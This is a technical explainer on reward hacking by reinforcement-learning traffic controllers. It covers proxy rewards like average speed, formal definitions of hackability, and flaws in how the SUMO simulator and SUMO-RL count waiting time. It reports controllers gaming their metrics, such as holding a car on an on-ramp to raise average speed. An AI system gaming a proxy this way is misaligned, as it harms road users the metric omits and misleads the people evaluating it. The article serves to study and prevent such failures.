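# Reward gaming by learned policies that optimise proxy metrics such as waiting time

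## Rewards, proxies and what counts as gaming

Reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a program scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the controller to score higher. Researchers have tried this on traffic lights, self-driving cars, insulin dosing and lockdown rules, mostly in simulation. The score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. In reward gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, the controller raises the score while the thing it stands for gets worse.

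### One traffic signal

Picture a signal where a main road crosses a side street. Every five seconds the controller reads how many cars are standing on each approach and decides which approach gets the green. The rule that turns the reading into the decision is the *policy*, these days usually a neural network. After each decision the program issues a number, the *reward*: say, minus one for every car standing still. Training aims at a high *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

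return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

The choice of γ strongly affects how much the later part of a long wait contributes to the sum. With γ = 0.99, a car still standing five minutes from now (sixty steps) counts 55% as much as a car standing now. With γ = 0.9, it counts less than 0.2% as much.

The formal definitions of gaming use another way to write the return. It is based on the *occupancy measure*, which lists how often a policy meets each situation and takes each action there, with the same discounting. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that situation and action, then adding up the results, gives the return up to a constant factor. Training changes which situations come up while the reward function stays fixed, so a reward that was sensible for the situations its designer had in mind may be a poor guide in the ones the policy ends up in.

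Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, point out that real tasks have many aims, often in conflict, and that designers fall back on a *proxy reward* because it is easier to measure or optimise than the *true reward*. A traffic signal, for example, has detector readings but no record of missed appointments. Pan et al. sort the resulting faults into three kinds. A proxy may include the right aims but give them the wrong weights. It may use a different quantity from the intended one, such as speed instead of travel time. Or it may cover too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

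### The car that stops on the ramp

The standard traffic example comes from the same paper, in which Pan and colleagues simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for how people drive behind other cars. A learned policy controlled the rest. For each of these cars, it observed the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then set the car's acceleration. The designers wanted a short average commute and used the average speed of all cars as the proxy.

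Some of the trained policies behaved as if those two were the same thing. The car merged, and the highway traffic slowed a little to let it in. Other policies, mostly those with larger networks, kept the car stopped on the ramp, so highway traffic no longer had to brake for anyone.

Invented numbers show how stopping a car on the ramp can raise the average speed. In this example, nineteen cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows to 25 m/s, the average is 25 m/s. If it stops and the others carry on at 30 m/s, the average is (19 × 30 + 0) / 20 = 28.5 m/s. With three of the twenty cars stopped on the ramp, the average is still 25.5 m/s, but with four it falls to 24 m/s. At these speeds, stopping gives a higher average than merging only when fewer than one car in six is stopped.

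If the same twenty cars are scored on average commute time over a 3 km stretch, each car takes 120 seconds when the ramp car merges. When the ramp car stops instead, the other nineteen take 100 seconds each, and the ramp car takes however long it sits there. The two averages are equal once it has sat for 500 seconds, and after that the stopped car makes the average commute worse without limit. The speed proxy doesn't account for how long a car has been stopped, so a driver stuck for an hour counts the same as one who stopped a second ago, as one zero among twenty speeds.

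Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reran the on-ramp case and measured the harm from optimising average speed. Their true reward was negative commute time, in thousands. A policy that imitated human driving scored −2.28. Training on average speed gave −57.38, about 25 times as bad, and training directly on the true reward gave −0.93 (medians of five training runs). The last result shows that a policy could handle the merge better than human drivers do.

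Higher speed can also come with lower throughput. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021) compares policies trained on different rewards in a similar simulated merge. Rewarding average speed instead of outflow made traffic nearly a fifth faster, but nearly a quarter fewer vehicles left the road each hour. The speed reward produced 19.34 m/s and 1,379 vehicles an hour, while the outflow reward produced 16.21 m/s and 1,804 vehicles an hour.

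### Three failures that look alike

A neglected approach looks the same from the roadside whichever of three different causes produced it, and the repair depends on the cause.

The reward may *leave something out*, as in the ramp example. An observer with a radar gun would have measured the same average speed there. The policy optimised the reward as written, which had no term for drivers who never arrive.

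The policy may instead improve the measurement without improving what it measures. In a toy example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a robot waters tomatoes, and its proxy gives extra credit for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered. Something similar could happen in traffic control if a detector restarted a car's waiting clock whenever the car moved. Two seconds of green would let the queue roll forward one car length and restart every clock, so the recorded wait would drop while drivers waited as long as before.

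The policy may also have been badly trained, perhaps because training included too few side-street cars for the network to learn to handle them. The proxy score distinguishes this from gaming, because a gaming policy scores well on the proxy, whereas a badly trained one scores worse than an ordinary fixed timer.

Measuring the same quantity a second way distinguishes an omission from a false measurement. If a camera count agrees with the detector, the reward is missing something and needs rewriting; otherwise, the detector or the counting rule needs fixing. More or better training is the remedy for bad learning, but it is the wrong one for the other two problems because a stronger optimiser may only find the gap between the reward and the intended goal faster.

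Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that many known examples of gaming are not optimal for the proxy, so a policy can game its proxy while only partly trained. They also discuss an older distinction between "tampering", where a policy corrupts the sensor or the stored score, and "gaming" in a narrow sense, where it earns an inappropriately high score without interfering with either. They find this distinction imprecise, because a reward function could penalise tampering like any other act, provided the state records its effects.

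Exploiting a simulator bug can also look like gaming a proxy, but the fault is in the simulated world. In an Atari game that Pan and colleagues used, the proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting little, and some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats such faults separately, as cases where one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. When a traffic signal policy trained in simulation relies on such a fault, its proxy score collapses on the street, whereas the score of a policy that games an omission in the proxy stays high.

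### Two definitions

Informally, a policy games a metric when its score rises but it serves the metric's purpose less well. This description does not specify the baseline for "less well", and the two main formal definitions use different baselines.

Skalse and colleagues compare policies in pairs. Write J₁(π) for the return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a given set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

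J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are a *hackable* pair if even one change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no change of policy does this, the pair is *unhackable*.

Their example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner, shows that leaving things out of a proxy is sometimes harmless. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

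A proxy can stop being harmless once policies can vary smoothly, for instance by giving the side street green with probability 0.30 or 0.31. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that has some volume, including the set of all randomised policies. On such a set, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, they must rank every policy in the same order. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies. The return is linear in those coordinates, so each reward corresponds to a direction, and better policies lie further along it. If two rewards have different directions, some small change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help, because that set also has volume.

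The exception is when a city will only ever choose among a finite set of policies, such as a dozen fixed timing plans. Some non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward then exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to this theorem: the plans' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Even when such a proxy exists, the one the city has picked may still be hackable.

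For a learned controller, then, practically every proxy is hackable, so the label doesn't distinguish good proxies from terrible ones. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. A reversal counts even when it involves a strange policy that would never arise in training.

Laidlaw and colleagues want a definition that sorts real cases, and they ask two things of it. It should exclude absurd proxies: someone who rewards the exact opposite of the goal and gets a bad result has not been gamed. And it should set a threshold, because a mediocre result is not yet gaming. One device does both jobs, a *trusted policy* (their term is base policy), meaning an existing controller of known behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions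 that occur under the trusted policy:

r = E[ (proxy − its mean)/(its standard deviation) × (true − its mean)/(its standard deviation) ] > 0.

Hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a trusted policy, but a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy does. Average speed meets the first condition under human-like driving, where fast traffic and short commutes go together. The policy that stops the car earns far less true reward than the human-like policy, so the case counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

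This definition also has weaknesses. Any positive correlation, however weak, is enough for a metric to qualify as a proxy. A policy that simply learned badly can also perform worse than the trusted one, so it is worth checking that the proxy rose before calling the result hacking. The correlation also depends on whose driving supplies the data. Pan and colleagues computed it over whole runs of their own policies, early and late in training, and of the four cases they tested, only the on-ramp speed proxy had a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues computed it over single steps of human-like driving and found it clearly positive. Both results can be right, but if the trusted policy gave a negative correlation, average speed would not qualify as a proxy, and the most famous traffic example would not count as reward hacking under this definition.

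### The neglected side street

This example returns to the single signal and again uses invented numbers. The designers want total waiting to be low, but the proxy counts only waiting on the main road.

| Signal timing | Average wait, main road (1,000 cars/hour) | Average wait, side street (20 cars/hour) | Total waiting per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted fixed timer | 30 s | 40 s | 30,800 s |
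| Trained policy | 20 s | 400 s | 28,000 s |
| Another possible timing | 21 s | 40 s | 21,800 s |

This proxy is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues because, in the last two rows, the trained policy does better than the other timing on the main road but worse on total waiting. It was possible to establish that the proxy was hackable before training any policy.

Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, the trained policy is not reward hacking. Total waiting fell from 30,800 to 28,000 seconds, so the true reward is higher than under the fixed timer, even though side-street drivers now wait ten times as long. Their average wait would have to pass 540 seconds before the policy counted as reward hacking. The correlation test does not reveal the problem either. Under the fixed timer, the side street contributes 800 of the 30,800 seconds, under 3%, so main-road waiting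 tracks the total closely whatever happens there, and the match would be even closer if the side-street group were smaller.

The second verdict is only as reliable as the true reward it assumes. Suppose the designers want nobody to wait more than two minutes, and assume for simplicity that every car waits the average time for its road. Then the fixed timer makes nobody wait too long, but the trained policy does this to twenty drivers an hour, which is hacking by any definition. If the designers care only about total waiting, they can't object to the 400 seconds, only to having missed the better timing. Neither definition determines which of these goals is the true one, so someone has to specify how the side street should be treated before anyone can judge whether the policy is gaming its reward.

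The trusted policy needs the same scrutiny. If the old timer kept side-street drivers waiting ten minutes, a new policy that keeps them waiting nine easily passes a comparison with it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead proposes comparing against the value that results if no one deploys the agent, and calls anything below that detrimental. Where a learned controller replaces a working timer, this baseline is still the timer, including its faults. At a junction that never had a signal, the baseline is traffic without one, which may have served the side street rather well.

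## Choosing how waiting is measured

"Waiting time" has no single definition in traffic software. A program needs rules for when a wait begins, what interrupts it, how far back the record goes and whose waits count toward the total. In an invented example, a side-street driver sets off 60 seconds late because her entry road is full. She joins the queue at once, stops for 150 seconds, rolls forward one car length in 4 seconds and stops for another 90. Just before her light turns green, four common measures give different values for her waiting time.

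| Measure | Recorded wait |
|---|---|
| Time since the car last moved | 90 s |
| Standing time within the last 100 seconds | 96 s |
| All standing time since the car entered the road | 240 s |
| Time since the driver meant to leave | 304 s |

An *accounting gap* is a difference between the wait a person experiences and the wait a program records. A policy can use such a gap to raise its score without serving anyone sooner. Determining whether a trained policy has used a particular gap requires evidence about that policy's behaviour.

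### What the simulator counts

Most of this research runs in simulation, usually in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), a free program that simulates each vehicle individually. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on learned control of several junctions at once, and 25 of them used SUMO.

SUMO treats a vehicle as waiting while its speed is below 0.1 m/s and resets the counter to zero when the vehicle moves faster. SUMO's basic counter therefore normally restarts whenever a queue rolls forward, which the previous section described as a hypothetical detector fault. *How to calculate the sojourn time of à vehicle on a lane* (2022), on SUMO's mailing list, advises extra bookkeeping when a vehicle waits for more than one cycle of the light. The speed threshold also excludes very slow movement, so a car that creeps along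 at 0.2 m/s for ten minutes, covering 120 metres, adds no waiting time.

SUMO also offers an *accumulated* waiting time, which does not reset when the vehicle moves but covers only a sliding window, by default the last 100 seconds. Radi (2022), in *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues*, asked the mailing list why accumulated waiting was often lower than the waiting time in SUMO's own trip records, and the developer Jakob Erdmann pointed to the window as the reason. Old waiting drops out of the window while the driver is still in the queue, so a car that stands for 60 seconds and then creeps for 100 has an accumulated wait of zero.

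By default, SUMO also *teleports* the first vehicle at a junction once it has stood for 300 seconds, on the assumption that traffic is gridlocked. The program takes the vehicle off the road and puts it back on the next road of its route that has room. Until a road has room, the vehicle moves along its route outside the network. Time at a red light counts towards the 300 seconds, and Mirko told a user in *Teleport and traffic lights* that SUMO has no option to exclude that time.

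A side street that never gets a green light still empties slowly. SUMO teleports the first car past the signal after five minutes. The next car then moves up to the line, which restarts its waiting counter, and SUMO teleports it five minutes later. If 20 cars arrive each hour, up to 12 of them get past the red light this way. Erdmann (2021), in *Changing the re-insertion point of teleport*, described teleports as a stand-in for drivers' skill at finding a way round an obstruction, and warned that they "will likely skew results".

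According to SUMO's *TripInfo* documentation, the program writes a vehicle's entry when the vehicle arrives, so by default the trip records omit vehicles still travelling when the run ends, as well as those that never got onto the road. Suppose that in a one-hour run with teleporting switched off, 1,000 main-road drivers wait 20 seconds each and complete their trips, while 20 side-street drivers arrive evenly through the hour and never get a green light. The average wait in the trip records is 20 seconds. Including the stranded drivers' waits so far, which average half an hour, raises the mean to 55 seconds.

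The option *write-unfinished* adds the missing entries for trips under way, and *write-undeparted* adds those for vehicles still waiting to enter. The second option was not always available. In *question about tripInfo* (2019), Erdmann answered that the file only ever contained inserted vehicles, so averages that older papers took from it probably leave out vehicles that were still waiting to enter. In his reply to Radi, he also suggested adding *time loss* and *departure delay*, which are both recorded. Time loss is the time a vehicle loses by driving below its ideal speed, including by creeping, and departure delay is the time it waits before it can enter. The sum covers most of what the four measures in the first table count differently.

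### What the SUMO-RL toolkit changes

Many researchers use SUMO through SUMO-RL, Lucas Alegre's toolkit for training traffic signal controllers, which replaces some of the simulator's defaults. SUMO-RL's *Sumo Environment* documentation page lists the toolkit's values, and Debian's manual page for SUMO 1.18 lists the simulator's.

| Setting | SUMO default | SUMO-RL default |
|---|---|---|
| Window for accumulated waiting | 100 s | 1,000 s |
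| Teleport a vehicle after it has stood for | 300 s | never |
| Discard a vehicle that cannot enter after | never | never |

The toolkit's longer window and its ban on teleporting make long waits much more visible, but they also mean that a real gridlock lasts until the run ends. The setting in the last row is worth checking in any inherited configuration, because a positive value would delete stranded vehicles from the demand together with their waits. Both programs store "never" as −1, which the SUMO-RL page describes as "no delay".

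SUMO-RL also has a setting for the longest permitted green, but does not enforce it by default. A policy can therefore hold the main road at green indefinitely while small roads wait, and nothing in the toolkit stops it. In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020) limited greens to 50 seconds in their experiments. Anyone who reuses their reward with the toolkit's defaults does so without that limit.

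### The reward that pays waiting back

SUMO-RL's default reward is the change in waiting from one decision to the next. Hugging Face's OpenEnv, a newer framework that wraps the toolkit, keeps the same default, as Hugging Face's *SUMO-RL Environment* page shows. In the notation of Alegre and colleagues,

r_t = W_t − W_(t+1),

where W_t is the waiting so far of all vehicles that are on the roads leading to the junction at step t. If a car stands through a five-second step, W rises by 5 and the reward falls by 5. When the car drives off, its whole record leaves W, so the reward rises by everything the car had waited.

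Over a complete run without discounting, the charges and the repayments cancel:

(W_0 − W_1) + (W_1 − W_2) + … + (W_(T−1) − W_T) = W_0 − W_T.

If the roads start empty, the total is −W_T, where W_T is the waiting time of the drivers still there at the end. A policy therefore gets a total of zero whether it makes 1,000 drivers wait ten seconds each or five minutes each, provided that it clears the junction by the end.

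Discounting prevents the full cancellation. In the discounted sum, W_1 appears once with weight −1 and once with weight +γ, which leaves −(1−γ)W_1. W_2 appears with weights −γ and +γ², which leaves −(1−γ)γW_2, and so on. Over a long run,

return = W_0 − (1−γ) Σ_(t≥1) γ^(t−1) W_t.

Alegre and colleagues say that agents which maximise this reward reduce waiting at the junction. This follows from the algebra only when γ is below 1, because a high return then requires a low W at every later step, with nearer steps counting more. This reward also has an advantage over simpler ones, which is that a policy gains more by releasing cars that have waited longer. A car's entry in W grows while it stands, so a car that has waited five minutes counts five times as much as a car that has waited one.

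The sliding window limits that merit. After a car has stood for 100 seconds, its entry in a 100-second window stays at 100 for as long as it keeps waiting. The difference W_t − W_(t+1) for that car is then zero at each step, so another minute at the red light does not directly reduce the reward. The delay is penalised only indirectly, because the reward of 100 that offsets the earlier penalties comes later and is discounted more.

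The next table shows a single car's total effect on the return under three rewards, discounted to the moment the car stops. It assumes five-second steps and γ = 0.99. The last column is a penalty that subtracts the seconds the car spends stopped in each step and never adds them back.

| The car leaves after | Difference reward, 100 s window | Difference reward, 1,000 s window | Plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
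| 100 seconds | −9 | −9 | −91 |
| 5 minutes | −36 | −62 | −226 |
| 10 minutes | −61 | −171 | −350 |
| never | −91 | −433 | −500 |

With the 100-second window, no single wait can add more than 91 to the penalty, however long it lasts, and the second five minutes of a wait add less than the first (25 against 36). With the 1,000-second window, the second five minutes add more (109 against 62), which is what a designer who worries about stranded drivers would want. SUMO-RL's override therefore makes a large difference, and a builder who copies the formula into a script that runs SUMO directly gets the weaker penalty unless the script also changes the window. Even the longer window fills up after nearly 17 minutes.

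Two other simulator rules make this worse. If teleporting is on, a teleported car's waiting drops out of W when it leaves the approach, and the reward rises as though the signal had let the car through. The simulator also limits how many cars a road can hold. A single 150-metre lane has room for about 20 standing cars at 7.5 metres each. Once the lane is full and every car on it has waited for the full 100-second window, the side street contributes 2,000 seconds to W, and that figure does not grow however many more cars are waiting to enter.

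The plain penalty corresponds to the most popular reward in the literature, the negative of the queue length. Multiplying the number of standing cars by the length of the step gives the standing time in that step, so the sum over a run is the total standing time of all drivers, including those who have since left. Zhang and colleagues list 12 papers out of 44 that use only queue length. This reward avoids the cancelling, but it still depends on the detectors covering the whole queue.

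### Traffic that never gets in

An average travel time can leave out vehicles that never enter the network. In *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 21 signals based on the German city of Ingolstadt, with 4,240 vehicles due to depart in about an hour and two blockages in each scenario. They ran each controller 25 times and reported two averages. The first is the travel time of vehicles that entered the network, measured from entry. The second covers every scheduled vehicle from its scheduled departure and, for a vehicle that never enters, counts all the time left in the run. They warn that under heavy demand a controller can lower the first average by admitting less traffic, without serving the demand any better.

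| Controller | Vehicles never inserted | Average travel time, admitted vehicles | Average travel time, all scheduled vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | 27 | 321.7 s | 332.8 s |
| MaxPressure | 193 | 227.0 s | 309.5 s |
| MaxPressure with upstream counts | 15 | 262.5 s | 268.2 s |
| MPLight | 162 | 270.9 s | 339.5 s |
| GNN-MPC | 12 | 228.6 s | 232.8 s |

MaxPressure is a hand-written rule that compares the traffic before and after the junction and gives a green light where the imbalance is largest. MPLight is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. GNN-MPC, the controller Nguyen and colleagues propose, predicts traffic with a learned model and plans its signals from the prediction.

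MaxPressure and GNN-MPC are indistinguishable when judged on admitted vehicles, but GNN-MPC is 77 seconds better when judged on all scheduled vehicles. When the researchers added counts of cars queuing further upstream to MaxPressure, the average for admitted vehicles got 35.5 seconds worse while the average for all scheduled vehicles got 41.3 seconds better, so someone who saw only the first figure would have rejected the improvement. MPLight beats the fixed timer by 51 seconds on the average for admitted vehicles and trails it by 7 seconds on the average for all scheduled vehicles, though a 7-second difference is small enough to be chance.

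The explanation is that the controllers measure queues only on the separate lanes at the stop line, over at most 200 metres. In this network 154 of the 158 lanes are shorter than that, with a median of 24 metres, so a queue soon extends back past the start of its lane. Under MaxPressure, about 47% of the stopped vehicles stood upstream of those lanes, where it did not count them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a controller which minimises only the measured queue may favour decisions that hold vehicles where no detector counts them.

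The experiment shows a gap in how waiting is counted, but it does not show a policy learning to exploit that gap. MaxPressure does not learn, and although MPLight is a learned policy that left 162 vehicles outside the network, nobody tested whether its training had rewarded it for that. The gap also depends on congestion at the edges of the map. On the paper's second network, a grid of 16 signals with longer lanes, every vehicle got in and the two averages never differed by more than 0.2 seconds.

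Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is easy to copy. They put every scheduled vehicle in exactly one of four groups: finished within the hour, finished in a 43-second extension, still on the road, or never inserted. The four counts must add up to the demand. For MaxPressure they are 3,753, 52, 242 and 193, which total 4,240. Teleported vehicles stay in the averages with their full travel time. That matters particularly for learned controllers, since one of them, IDQN, had 62 to 92 teleports per run, while GNN-MPC had 15 to 21.

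The average is still biased by the end of the run, because a vehicle due two minutes before the end can contribute at most two minutes of waiting, however badly the controller handles it. This makes controllers that leave many vehicles stranded look better than they are. To check the effect, Nguyen and colleagues left out every vehicle due in the last four minutes. GNN-MPC's lead over each of the other controllers grew by 5 to 7%, and no comparison changed sign.

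### Whose waiting counts

Measuring waiting time accurately does not help people whose waiting the reward leaves out. Of the 44 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only two included pedestrians in the reward. One combined pedestrian waiting with five other terms, and the other counted delayed travellers, whether they were on foot, in cars or on public transport. In the remaining 42, a pedestrian could wait twenty seconds or three minutes, and the reward would change only if cars were affected.

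The review also proposes a pedestrian-aware controller, so its authors had a reason to look for this gap, and it covers only papers that study several junctions at once. Still, two out of 44 is so low that only a very different selection of papers would change the impression.

The unit of measurement matters as well as the group being measured. If the reward counts vehicles, a bus with 40 passengers gets the same weight as a car carrying only its driver. Counting people gives the bus more weight, but the controller then needs an estimate of how many are on board. Controllers that count pedestrians are covered later, with the other rewritten objectives.

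### How much the choice of reward matters

The best direct comparison is now several years old. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) built a SUMO model of a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester and fitted it to three and a half months of sensor data. They changed only the reward, keeping the network, inputs and training method the same. For each reward they trained ten policies, kept the best, and tested it 100 times at each of three demand levels: 1,714, 2,117 and 2,400 vehicles an hour, the last slightly more than the junction can serve. They scored each policy by the average time a vehicle spent stopped.

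| Reward used in training | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, multiplied by estimated demand | 6.13 s | 8.22 s | 14.33 s |
| Queue length | 6.59 s | 8.97 s | 16.21 s |
| Stopped time | 6.64 s | 11.88 s | 26.27 s |
| Change in stopped time | 7.15 s | 16.59 s | 29.21 s |
| Throughput | 28.02 s | 51.16 s | 55.72 s |
| Vehicle-actuated signal, no learning | 8.70 s | 14.76 s | 27.9 s |

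At low demand, the choice of reward hardly matters, as long as it isn't throughput. At high demand, a poor choice roughly doubles the wait, and throughput nearly quadruples it. The throughput reward counts vehicles that clear the junction and has no term for waiting. The policy trained on it did worse than an ordinary signal that extends its green while cars keep arriving.

The third row is odd because the policy trained to reduce stopped time made drivers wait almost twice as long as the policy trained on speed. This looks like poor learning rather than reward gaming, because the policy did badly on nearly the same measure it was trained to improve. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that stopped time includes information from earlier moments, whereas speeds and queue lengths describe the present, which suits the training method better. Their policies received only the last 12 seconds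 of detector readings, so they had little basis for estimating how long a car had already been stopped. The researchers also note that speed reflects cars crawling in a jam, which stopped time leaves out.

It was also surprising that the difference rewards all did poorly, since seven earlier studies had used one based on the change in delay. I would not drop SUMO-RL's default difference reward on this evidence alone, because the discount factor was 0.8, so a reward ten decisions ahead counted for only about 11% of its full value. Ten decisions take just six seconds while a policy is extending a green. A higher discount factor or another learning method could change the ranking of the rewards.

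The reward based on average speed performed best at this junction, though the same measure produced the car that stopped on the ramp. These findings are compatible because Cabrejas Egea and colleagues judged their policies by the average wait over the whole junction, which can hide long waits on a side street. Their simulation also had no pedestrians. The study is therefore good evidence that the reward affects how well a policy learns, but weak evidence that the policy trained on the best-performing reward treated everyone acceptably.

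### A checklist

These choices need an answer before training starts, and the answers belong in any report of the results.

- When does a wait begin? Start the clock at the scheduled departure, or add the departure delay afterwards.
- Does movement reset the clock? Use time loss if queues creep, and keep a running total for each vehicle if they stop and start.
- How long is the window? Make it longer than the longest wait that the reward should penalise, and read the value from the configuration that actually ran.
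- What happens to a vehicle that stands too long? Switch teleporting off, or count the teleports and charge each vehicle its full travel time.
- What happens to a driver's waiting when the driver leaves? With a difference reward, state γ and the window together, and compare the return with total waiting over the run.
- Where does the detectors' view end? Find the approaches whose queues outgrow it and count the cars beyond, at least in simulation.
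- Does every scheduled vehicle appear somewhere? Write out unfinished and undeparted trips, and check that the groups add up to the demand.
- Does the result depend on where the run stops? Recompute it without the last few minutes of departures.
- Who is in the sum? List pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, and say whether the unit is a vehicle or a person.
- Is there a longest red or green, and does the software enforce it?
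- Which summary decides? Choose between an average, a tail wait (the wait that only a small share of users exceed) and a count of missed deadlines, the last being common in computing.
- Is the training reward also the judge? It need not be. A policy can train on speed, provided that someone then measures how long people waited.

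## Why the lowest average wait can leave a small road waiting

Even if the program records every second that each driver waits, a policy with the lowest possible average wait can still leave a few drivers at a red light for minutes. Better measurement or training does not fix this, because those long waits are part of the policy that minimises the average.

### A side street with one car every two minutes

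In this invented example, a main road carries 0.4 vehicles a second, and vehicles leave its queue at 0.5 a second on green. The side street gets one car every 120 seconds. The signal has to stop the main road for 15 seconds to let side-street traffic out.

Six cars queue on the main road during the stop. Afterwards the queue shrinks by only 0.1 vehicles a second, because new cars keep joining it, so it needs another 60 seconds to clear. By then 30 drivers have lost 7.5 seconds each on average, and none has lost more than 15. LibreTexts' *Traffic Signals*, an online textbook chapter, gives the general formula. For a stop of R seconds on a road with arrival rate q and discharge rate s,

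cost of one stop = qR² / (2(1 − q/s)) = 0.4 × 15² / (2 × 0.2) = 225 vehicle-seconds.

In a total or an average, thirty drivers who lose 7.5 seconds each weigh as much as one driver who loses 225 seconds.

Now let the signal serve the side street every T seconds, whether or not a car is there. The main road's cost per second is 225/T. On the side street, T/120 cars arrive in each interval and wait T/2 seconds on average, which comes to T/240 per second. The sum

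225/T + T/240

is smallest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(225 × 240) ≈ 232 seconds.

| Side street gets a green every | Mean wait, main road | Mean wait, side street | Mean wait, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 6.3 s | 45 s | 7.0 s |
| 232 s | 2.4 s | 116 s | 4.7 s |
| 600 s | 0.9 s | 300 s | 7.0 s |

At the optimum, side-street drivers wait nearly two minutes on average and up to 232 seconds. Serving them every 90 seconds would cut their mean wait by 71 seconds and add 2.3 seconds to the overall mean. As the last row shows, the overall mean alone is not enough to judge a controller, since a mean of 7.0 seconds is compatible with a side-street wait of either 45 seconds or five minutes.

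The formula assumes that traffic flows smoothly. Rouphail, Tarko and Li, in *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*, restrict it to roads that use up to about half of their capacity, because in busier traffic some queues fail to clear before the next red. The main road here uses 86% of its capacity with the 232-second interval and 96% with the 90-second one. Webster's 1958 formula, which Rouphail and colleagues reproduce, adds terms for random arrivals. Under that formula, the main road's mean wait is about 6 seconds with the longer interval and 31 seconds with the shorter one, and the interval with the lowest average wait is between five and six minutes. When traffic is random, minimising the average wait therefore leaves the side street waiting even longer, and shortening the side street's wait delays the main road much more than the table suggests.

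### Holding out for a second car

Many signals have a detector on the minor road, so they can avoid stopping the main road when no one is waiting there. A detector shortens the waits in the example, but the controller can still neglect the minor road. If cars arrive there exactly 120 seconds apart, the controller can choose how many to let queue before it stops the main road.

| Cars collected before each stop | Waits on the side street | Mean wait, all drivers |
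|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 4.6 s |
| 2 | 120 s and 0 s | 3.5 s |
| 3 | 240 s, 120 s and 0 s | 4.0 s |

The controller achieves the lowest average wait by making the first driver of each pair on the side street wait two minutes for the second. Serving each car as it arrives would remove all waiting on the side street but add 1.1 seconds to the overall average. If the cars arrive at random and the controller still waits for a second car, the first driver's wait has no upper limit, and about one in twenty of these drivers waits more than six minutes.

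Heyman (1966) derived this kind of rule in *Optimal Operating Policies for Stochastic Service Systems*, for a queue where starting the server and keeping customers waiting both cost money. He proved that the cheapest policy starts the server once n customers are present and shuts it down when none are left. For a traffic signal, the 225 vehicle-seconds of main-road delay take the place of the start-up cost.

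The detector matters more when side-street cars are rarer. With one car every 20 minutes, the best fixed interval lengthens to about 12 minutes, whereas a controller with a detector does best by serving each car immediately. Holding one driver for another 20 minutes would add far more waiting than it would save by stopping the main road one less time.

### How discounting turns a long wait into an endless one

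That last argument depends on counting the whole wait. But most learned policies maximise a discounted return, and discounting limits how much one stranded driver can lower that return, however long the wait lasts.

Take a reward of minus one for each waiting car in each second, with a discount factor of 0.99 per second. A car left at the red light forever costs

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

The main road's delay, by contrast, falls almost entirely within 75 seconds of the decision to stop its traffic, so discounting reduces it only from 225 to about 169. Serving a lone car therefore adds more discounted delay (169) than never serving it (100), so a policy that maximises this return never serves a lone car, however long it has been waiting.

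A discount factor of 0.99 per second shrinks a future penalty by 1% for each second it is postponed. Postponing a penalty of 169 by one second therefore lowers it by about 1.7, while the waiting car adds only 1, so the policy scores better by postponing again every second. With two cars waiting, each second of delay adds 2, and serving them gives a lower total penalty than never serving them. Even then, if a third car is due 120 seconds later, waiting for it makes the total slightly lower still, and the first driver waits four minutes.

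A lone car gets its green only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.995 per second. This agrees with a remark in Heyman's proof that the server must start eventually when the interest rate is small. Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Optimal Switching On and Off the Entire Service Capacity*, found the same tendency in a service with unlimited parallel servers. If the operator never switches the service off again, a higher discount rate means more customers must be waiting before it is worthwhile to switch it on.

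The length of a decision step matters as much as the discount factor. A factor of 0.99 per five-second step, as in the previous section, is about 0.998 per second. The total discounted penalty is then about 500 for abandoning the car and about 212 for serving it, so the policy serves it. A builder can make this comparison before training. With γ expressed per second, one stranded car can add at most 1/(1 − γ) to the penalty. If stopping the main road once adds more than that, the policy earns a higher reward by leaving a lone car waiting.

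### The cμ rule

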